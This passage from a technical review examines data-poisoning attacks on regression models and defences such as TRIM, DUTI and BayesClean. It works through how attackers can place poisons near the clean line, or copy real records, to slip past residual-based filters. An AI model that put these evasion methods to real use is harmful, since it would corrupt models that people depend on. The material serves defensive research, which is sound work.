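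*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final evaluation as one optimisation problem. Any solution is a working attack, and a proof that no better solution exists is an exact certificate for that model, with its starting weights and order of training data fixed.

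They applied this to linear regression on 320 diabetes records with ten features. The attacker could alter up to 50 responses, each by a limited amount, and the optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. The attack maximised the training loss, which, as with Nopt, doesn't measure how much worse the predictions for new patients would be. Exact certificates are also hard to scale. On a classification task with 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. For larger attacks it gave valid but looser bounds, whereas the earlier interval methods certified nothing in any of the paper's tests.

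## 2026: attacks that limit their own visibility, and rejection by predictive variance

Certificates hold no matter how well an attacker hides the poisons, but only if there are few of them. If a fifth or a third of the data may be poisoned, the defender has to find the poisons, and an attacker who expects this can make them harder to find. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published an attack designed to balance damage against the risk of detection, tested existing defences against it, and proposed a new defence called BayesClean. Their evidence that older defences fail is stronger than their evidence that BayesClean works.

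### Damage minus risk

The attacker chooses the poisons to maximise

κ · MSE(V) − (1 − κ) · R,

where MSE(V) is the poisoned model's error on clean validation points and R is the risk of detection. The damage weight κ runs from 0 to 1 (the paper calls it α). At κ = 1 the attacker ignores concealment.

The attacker doesn't know which defence the victim uses, so R cannot copy a particular defence's test. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that attacks are often too hard to optimise when they include such a test as a strict constraint. They base R on the poisons' distance from the clean line, because TRIM, SEVER and similar defences reject points with large errors or gradients.

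The simplest measure of risk would be the poisons' MSE around the clean line. This is lowest exactly on the line, where a poison does no damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead draw two lines parallel to the clean one, one residual standard deviation σ above it and one below. R is the poisons' MSE around the upper line multiplied by their MSE around the lower line. For a single poison at distance r from the clean line, this gives

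R = (r − σ)²(r + σ)² = (r² − σ²)².

The risk is zero at a distance of σ, where ordinary noise hides a poison that still pulls on the fit. It rises to σ⁴ on the clean line itself and grows with the fourth power of r far away. (The paper describes the product as penalising points near the two outer lines, but the formula does the opposite.)

### Why both terms need rescaling

A fourth power soon grows much larger than a squared error. In the smoke example, where σ is 0.80, a poison at haze score 5 and reading 2 has a risk of 191 but raises the clean MSE only from 0.38 to 1.06. Unless κ is very close to 1, the attacker gives up nearly all the damage to avoid this risk. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw the same jump in a synthetic example, where the poison was an outlier at κ = 1 and close to the clean line at κ = 0.6, with nothing in between.

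They therefore divide each term by a reference value. For R, the reference is the highest risk reached in a first run of the whole attack with κ = 1. The attack adds poisons in batches, and the reference for the damage is the model's MSE before the current batch. The table applies this to one poison at haze score 5, with the five clean points as the validation set.

| κ | Poison's reading, no rescaling | Poison's reading, rescaled | Clean MSE, rescaled |
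|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.47 |

The clean line predicts 5.8 there. As κ falls, the rescaled attack gradually moves the poison towards that prediction, and the damage shrinks. At κ = 0.1 the poison adds 0.09 to the MSE, about a seventh of what the corner poison adds.

The same κ can conceal poisons to different degrees in different data, so a κ of 0.1 doesn't guarantee that they resemble noise. If the five smoke readings scattered only a tenth as much around their line and the permitted range stayed the same, even an attacker with κ = 0.1 would leave the poison in the corner. The clean MSE would be so small that any damage would be large relative to it.

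Like earlier attacks, this one starts from copies of clean records and follows the gradient of its objective. But it gets that gradient by training the model for a fixed number of steps, then working backwards through them to calculate how each poison affected the final weights. This makes the attack practical for neural networks too.

### The design of the test

| Dataset | Training records | Features | Trusted records for DUTI |
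|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 8 |
| Household energy use | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked linear regression on all four datasets and small neural networks on the first two. They compared defences at κ = 1, 0.3 and 0.1 and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. They replaced clean training records with poisons in six batches, each about 7.5 per cent of the training set, which brought the poisoning rate to 45 per cent. Most earlier tests stopped at 20 per cent.

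They measured each defence by its gain, the percentage by which it lowers the test MSE of the undefended poisoned model:

gain = 100 · (MSE without defence − MSE with defence) / MSE without defence.

A negative gain means that the defence made the model worse. In the 2018 test on house prices, RANSAC had a gain of 92 per cent and Huber regression a gain of −228 per cent. RANSAC's error was still far above the clean value, so a high gain doesn't mean that the model is usable. A low gain is hard to interpret when the attack is mild. If poisoning raises the MSE by 10 per cent, a defence that restores the clean error exactly gains only 9 per cent, and any harm it does to the clean data shows up as a loss.

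### Huber, TRIM, SEVER and Proda

Without a defence, the error rose with κ, so better-concealed poisons did less damage. But at κ = 0.1, where concealment dominates, the defences mostly increased the error. Huber regression did poorly at every κ on every dataset except household energy use. Even at κ = 1, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates, for example below 15 per cent, and did harm at higher ones. TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly followed this pattern.

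The neural networks had larger errors than the linear models under attack, and the defences generally protected them less well. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test RANSAC. It is probably weak against concealed poisons because its inlier threshold is wide enough to admit them, but this conclusion is based on reasoning and small examples.

Some of the negative gains probably come from the settings. TRIM, SEVER and Proda always rejected 40 per cent of the training points. With 7.5 per cent poison, even a perfect choice would discard 35 per cent of the clean data, and with 45 per cent poison, at least one in twelve of the remaining points would still be a poison. Müller and colleagues had already found that TRIM does worse when it assumes too much poison. Proda also started from samples of five points, too few to determine any of the four models, the smallest of which has 14 coefficients.

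Huber regression may have been at a different disadvantage. The undefended linear models had no penalty on their weights, but they started at zero and trained for only 30 to 70 steps. Stopping early keeps weights small, much as a ridge penalty does. The Huber models could run for up to 10,000 iterations with a penalty of only 0.0001, so the comparison may have been as uneven as the one in 2018.

### Why a high poisoning rate defeats residuals

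In one synthetic test, TRIM was given the exact number of poisons, so a wrong rejection rate could not explain its errors. The clean points followed the line y = 0.8x with noise of standard deviation 1.2. At poisoning rates above about 24 per cent, TRIM still missed some poisons. In another synthetic example, it rejected several clean points and no poisons, and its line ended up farther from the clean line than the line fitted without a defence.

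Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that the poisons have pulled the model so far that the clean points now have errors as large as the poisons' errors. In the doctoral thesis *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, Carnerero Cano (2024) calls the number of poisons needed for this the "poisonability" of a model.

A simple case shows how it depends on distance. Spread many clean points evenly over x from 0 to 1, give them noise of standard deviation σ, and put all poisons at x = 1, a distance r below the clean line. With ρ = p/n, least squares leaves the two groups with these mean squared errors:

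- poisons: r²/(1 + 4ρ)²
- clean points: σ² + 4ρ²r²/(1 + 4ρ)²

If the poisons are very far from the line, their average error equals that of the clean points at a poisoning rate ε of 33 per cent. The rate falls to 24 per cent for poisons 3σ from the line and 17 per cent for poisons 2σ away. The match with the 24 per cent in the synthetic test is a coincidence, because the layouts differ. Poisons only σ away have smaller average errors than the clean points at any poisoning rate. An attacker can therefore defeat defences based on residuals by adding more poisons or by moving them closer to the line, though moving them closer reduces the damage.

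### DUTI and what trusted data buys

The one older defence that did well in most of the 2026 tests had extra information. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, introduced DUTI, which uses a few records that an expert has verified. It searches for the smallest changes to the training responses that would make the refitted model agree with the trusted records. Write δᵢ for the change to response i. For regression, DUTI minimises the sum of three terms:

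1. the model's average loss on the trusted records, multiplied by a confidence level;
2. its average loss on the training records with their changed responses;
3. γ times the average of |δᵢ|.

The model is always the one the learner would fit to the changed responses. The third term keeps most changes at exactly zero, and the records with non-zero changes are the suspects. DUTI starts with the largest γ that produces any suspects, then halves γ until there are more suspects than the expert is willing to check.

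The mountain sites, with 10 clean records and 11 poisons, show why the second term matters. Suppose an official monitor on a mountain supplies one trusted reading. The first term then requires a different mountain weight. Under least squares, this weight depends only on the sum of the 21 readings, so changing any of them could produce it. The second term favours changing the poisons, because the clean readings already lie near the corrected model.

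Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case with 100 points on a sine curve. They flipped one peak of 24 points from positive to negative and placed three trusted points near one side of it. DUTI found wrong points across the whole peak. Two simpler methods, one based on each point's influence and one on its distance from the trusted points, flagged only points near the trusted ones and missed half the errors.

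In the 2026 comparison, the trusted set was about 3 per cent of the size of the training set. DUTI did well except on the Boston data, where it had eight trusted records for a model with 14 coefficients. Many different models fit eight records equally well, which may explain the failure. DUTI can also accuse clean data. Zhang and colleagues list three situations in which a model contradicts correct trusted records even though the training responses are sound:

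- the model is too simple for the true relationship;
- the training data hardly cover the region of the trusted records;
- the data are noisy and the model overfits them.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) explains how so few records can help so much. It studies a "semi-verified" setting, with a small verified dataset and a large untrusted one, and relates it to a problem in which the algorithm may return a short list of answers as long as one of them is nearly right. For the mountain sites, the list would contain the clean weight and the attacker's weight, and one trusted reading could be enough to choose between them. Verified data can make the untrusted data usable only if some of the untrusted records are honest and have a structure that the algorithm can use.

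*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) uses a trusted reference set to check whole sources instead of single records. Its method needed only a relatively small clean set and learned successfully even when more than half of the data was corrupted or uninformative. This would suit a network of smoke sensors, since a modeller could compare each owner's sensors with official monitors. But the trusted data must cover the places where the attack happens, and no official monitor was near the plumes during the Camp fire.

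Carnerero Cano found that regularisation helps classifiers withstand poisoning when the modeller sets its strength on a trusted dataset. In the 2026 regression tests, however, cross-validation on clean data gave such a weak penalty that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues dropped regularisation.

### How BayesClean derives its interval

BayesClean needs no trusted records and no estimate of p. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which treats the weights as uncertain and calculates a probability distribution for them. Each response is a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise with variance 1/β. Before seeing the data, the model gives each weight a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. If X is the table of features and y the list of responses, the weights then have a normal distribution with

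- covariance Σ = (βXᵀX + λI)⁻¹
- mean μ = βΣXᵀy.

The mean is the ridge regression solution with penalty λ/β. For a record with features x, the model predicts μᵀx, with a predictive variance of

1/β + xᵀΣx.

The first part of the predictive variance is the estimated noise, 1/β, and the second is the uncertainty about the weights. If β were fixed, more data could only narrow the predictive distribution. But BayesClean estimates β from the training set, and its estimate of 1/β is close to the sum of squared residuals divided by the difference between the number of records and the number of well-determined weights. Poisons that disagree with the clean data enlarge the residuals, which raises this estimate and widens the predictive distribution.

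BayesClean then compares each training response with its prediction. It accepts points within c₁ predictive standard deviations, flags those between c₁ and c₂ for inspection, and rejects the rest. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 1.5 for every dataset and poisoning rate. They rejected all flagged points, so c₂ had no effect on their results.

In the linear tests, BayesClean's gains were steadier than those of the other defences and sometimes increased with the poisoning rate. It beat most of them at poisoning rates above roughly 20 to 30 per cent, including when the attack was concealed. At low rates and κ = 1, it performed about as well as they did. In the synthetic example where TRIM failed above 24 per cent, BayesClean still filtered out the poisons at 30 per cent. It was competitive in most of the neural network tests, although some gains were negative.

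### Is the predictive variance responsible?

If the prior is weak, xᵀΣx is approximately the record's leverage times 1/β. The average leverage is at most 5.5 per cent in the four datasets, so uncertainty about the weights widens the interval by less than 3 per cent on average. BayesClean is then close to a much simpler rule that fits the model once and discards every point more than half a residual standard deviation from it.

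This rule is severe, because with normal errors and no poison, 62 per cent of the clean points lie outside the interval. BayesClean doesn't require the defender to set how many points to reject, but its cut-off implies a proportion higher than the 40 per cent that TRIM, SEVER and Proda discarded. BayesClean can therefore remove every poison when the data contain 45 per cent poison, which the other three cannot do.

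The strict cut-off does help at high poisoning rates. Suppose the clean points in the example with poisons at x = 1 are noiseless. Each poison then has a residual of 1.6 standard deviations at a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, 1.1 at 30 per cent and 0.7 at 45 per cent. A cut-off of 0.5 removes all the poisons at each of these rates and leaves some clean points in the middle of the range, so a fit to the remaining points recovers the clean line. A cut-off of 1.5 would fail at 30 per cent. The Bayesian model contributes almost nothing in this example. To find out what it adds on real data, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues could have compared BayesClean with the same cut-off applied to ordinary residuals, and with a version of TRIM that discards 62 per cent of the points.

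BayesClean's printed algorithm also doesn't match its description. As described, BayesClean rejects points outside an interval around the mean prediction, which would mean accepting a point when |y − m| ≤ c₁s, where m is its prediction and s its predictive standard deviation. The printed algorithm instead accepts a point when |y| ≤ |m + c₁s|. The table compares the two rules, without the prior, on the smoke data with one boxed sensor.

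| Haze score, reading | Residual | Predictive standard deviation | Interval rule | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −0.68 | 2.07 | keep | keep |
| 2, 3 | −0.10 | 1.88 | keep | keep |
| 3, 5 | 1.48 | 1.79 | reject | reject |
| 4, 4 | 0.05 | 1.81 | keep | keep |
| 5, 6 | 1.63 | 1.94 | reject | reject |
| 5, 2 (poison) | −2.38 | 1.94 | reject | keep |

The interval rule removes the poison and two clean readings, which raises the slope from the undefended 0.425 to 0.64, still well below the clean 0.90. The printed rule has no lower limit for positive readings. It keeps the poison and rejects the two clean readings that conflict with the poison, and the slope falls to 0.10. For strongly negative predictions, it would reject even points exactly on the fitted line.

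The absolute values may be a notation mistake that did not affect the experiments, since a defence that behaved like this would probably not produce the reported gains. But anyone who implements BayesClean from the printed algorithm could end up with a filter that protects poisons.

### An attacker who knows the cut-off

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not adapt their attack to BayesClean. The risk term places the safest poisons one residual standard deviation from the clean line, while BayesClean rejects points half a standard deviation from the fitted line. An attacker who knew this could move the poisons closer.

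In the earlier example with 80 clean points and 20 poisons at x = 1, suppose the clean responses have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the poisons lie 0.094 below the clean line, the fit leaves each of them with a residual of 0.047, just within half the estimated standard deviation. The interval rule then keeps all 20 poisons and rejects about 52 of the clean points, so the poisons' share of the data rises from 20 to about 41 per cent. The slope is 0.50 for the clean line, 0.43 without a defence and about 0.38 after BayesClean. The damage remains modest, but BayesClean nearly triples the extra error on clean points, from 6 to 16 per cent of the noise variance.

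Results for classifiers suggest that adapting an attack to the defence can matter much more than this. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* describes three attacks designed to get past common anomaly filters. With 3 per cent poison, they raised the test error of a spam filter from 3 to 24 per cent and that of a film review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent. No one appears to have published a comparable test of BayesClean or an independent replication of its results.

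Another attack would avoid unusual points entirely by deleting or duplicating real observations. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows how this can steer a Bayesian model towards conclusions the attacker chooses. The attack limits both the total number of changes and the number of copies of any one record. The problem would be convex if fractional copies were possible, so one of the paper's methods solves that version, then rounds to whole copies.

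They did not test BayesClean, but its rule cannot distinguish a copy from the original, because both have the same features and response. In the smoke data, adding two copies of the reading at haze score 4 lowers the slope from 0.90 to 0.79. A check for identical records would find exact copies, but an attacker could alter each one slightly, and uncompromised sensors sometimes repeat a value.
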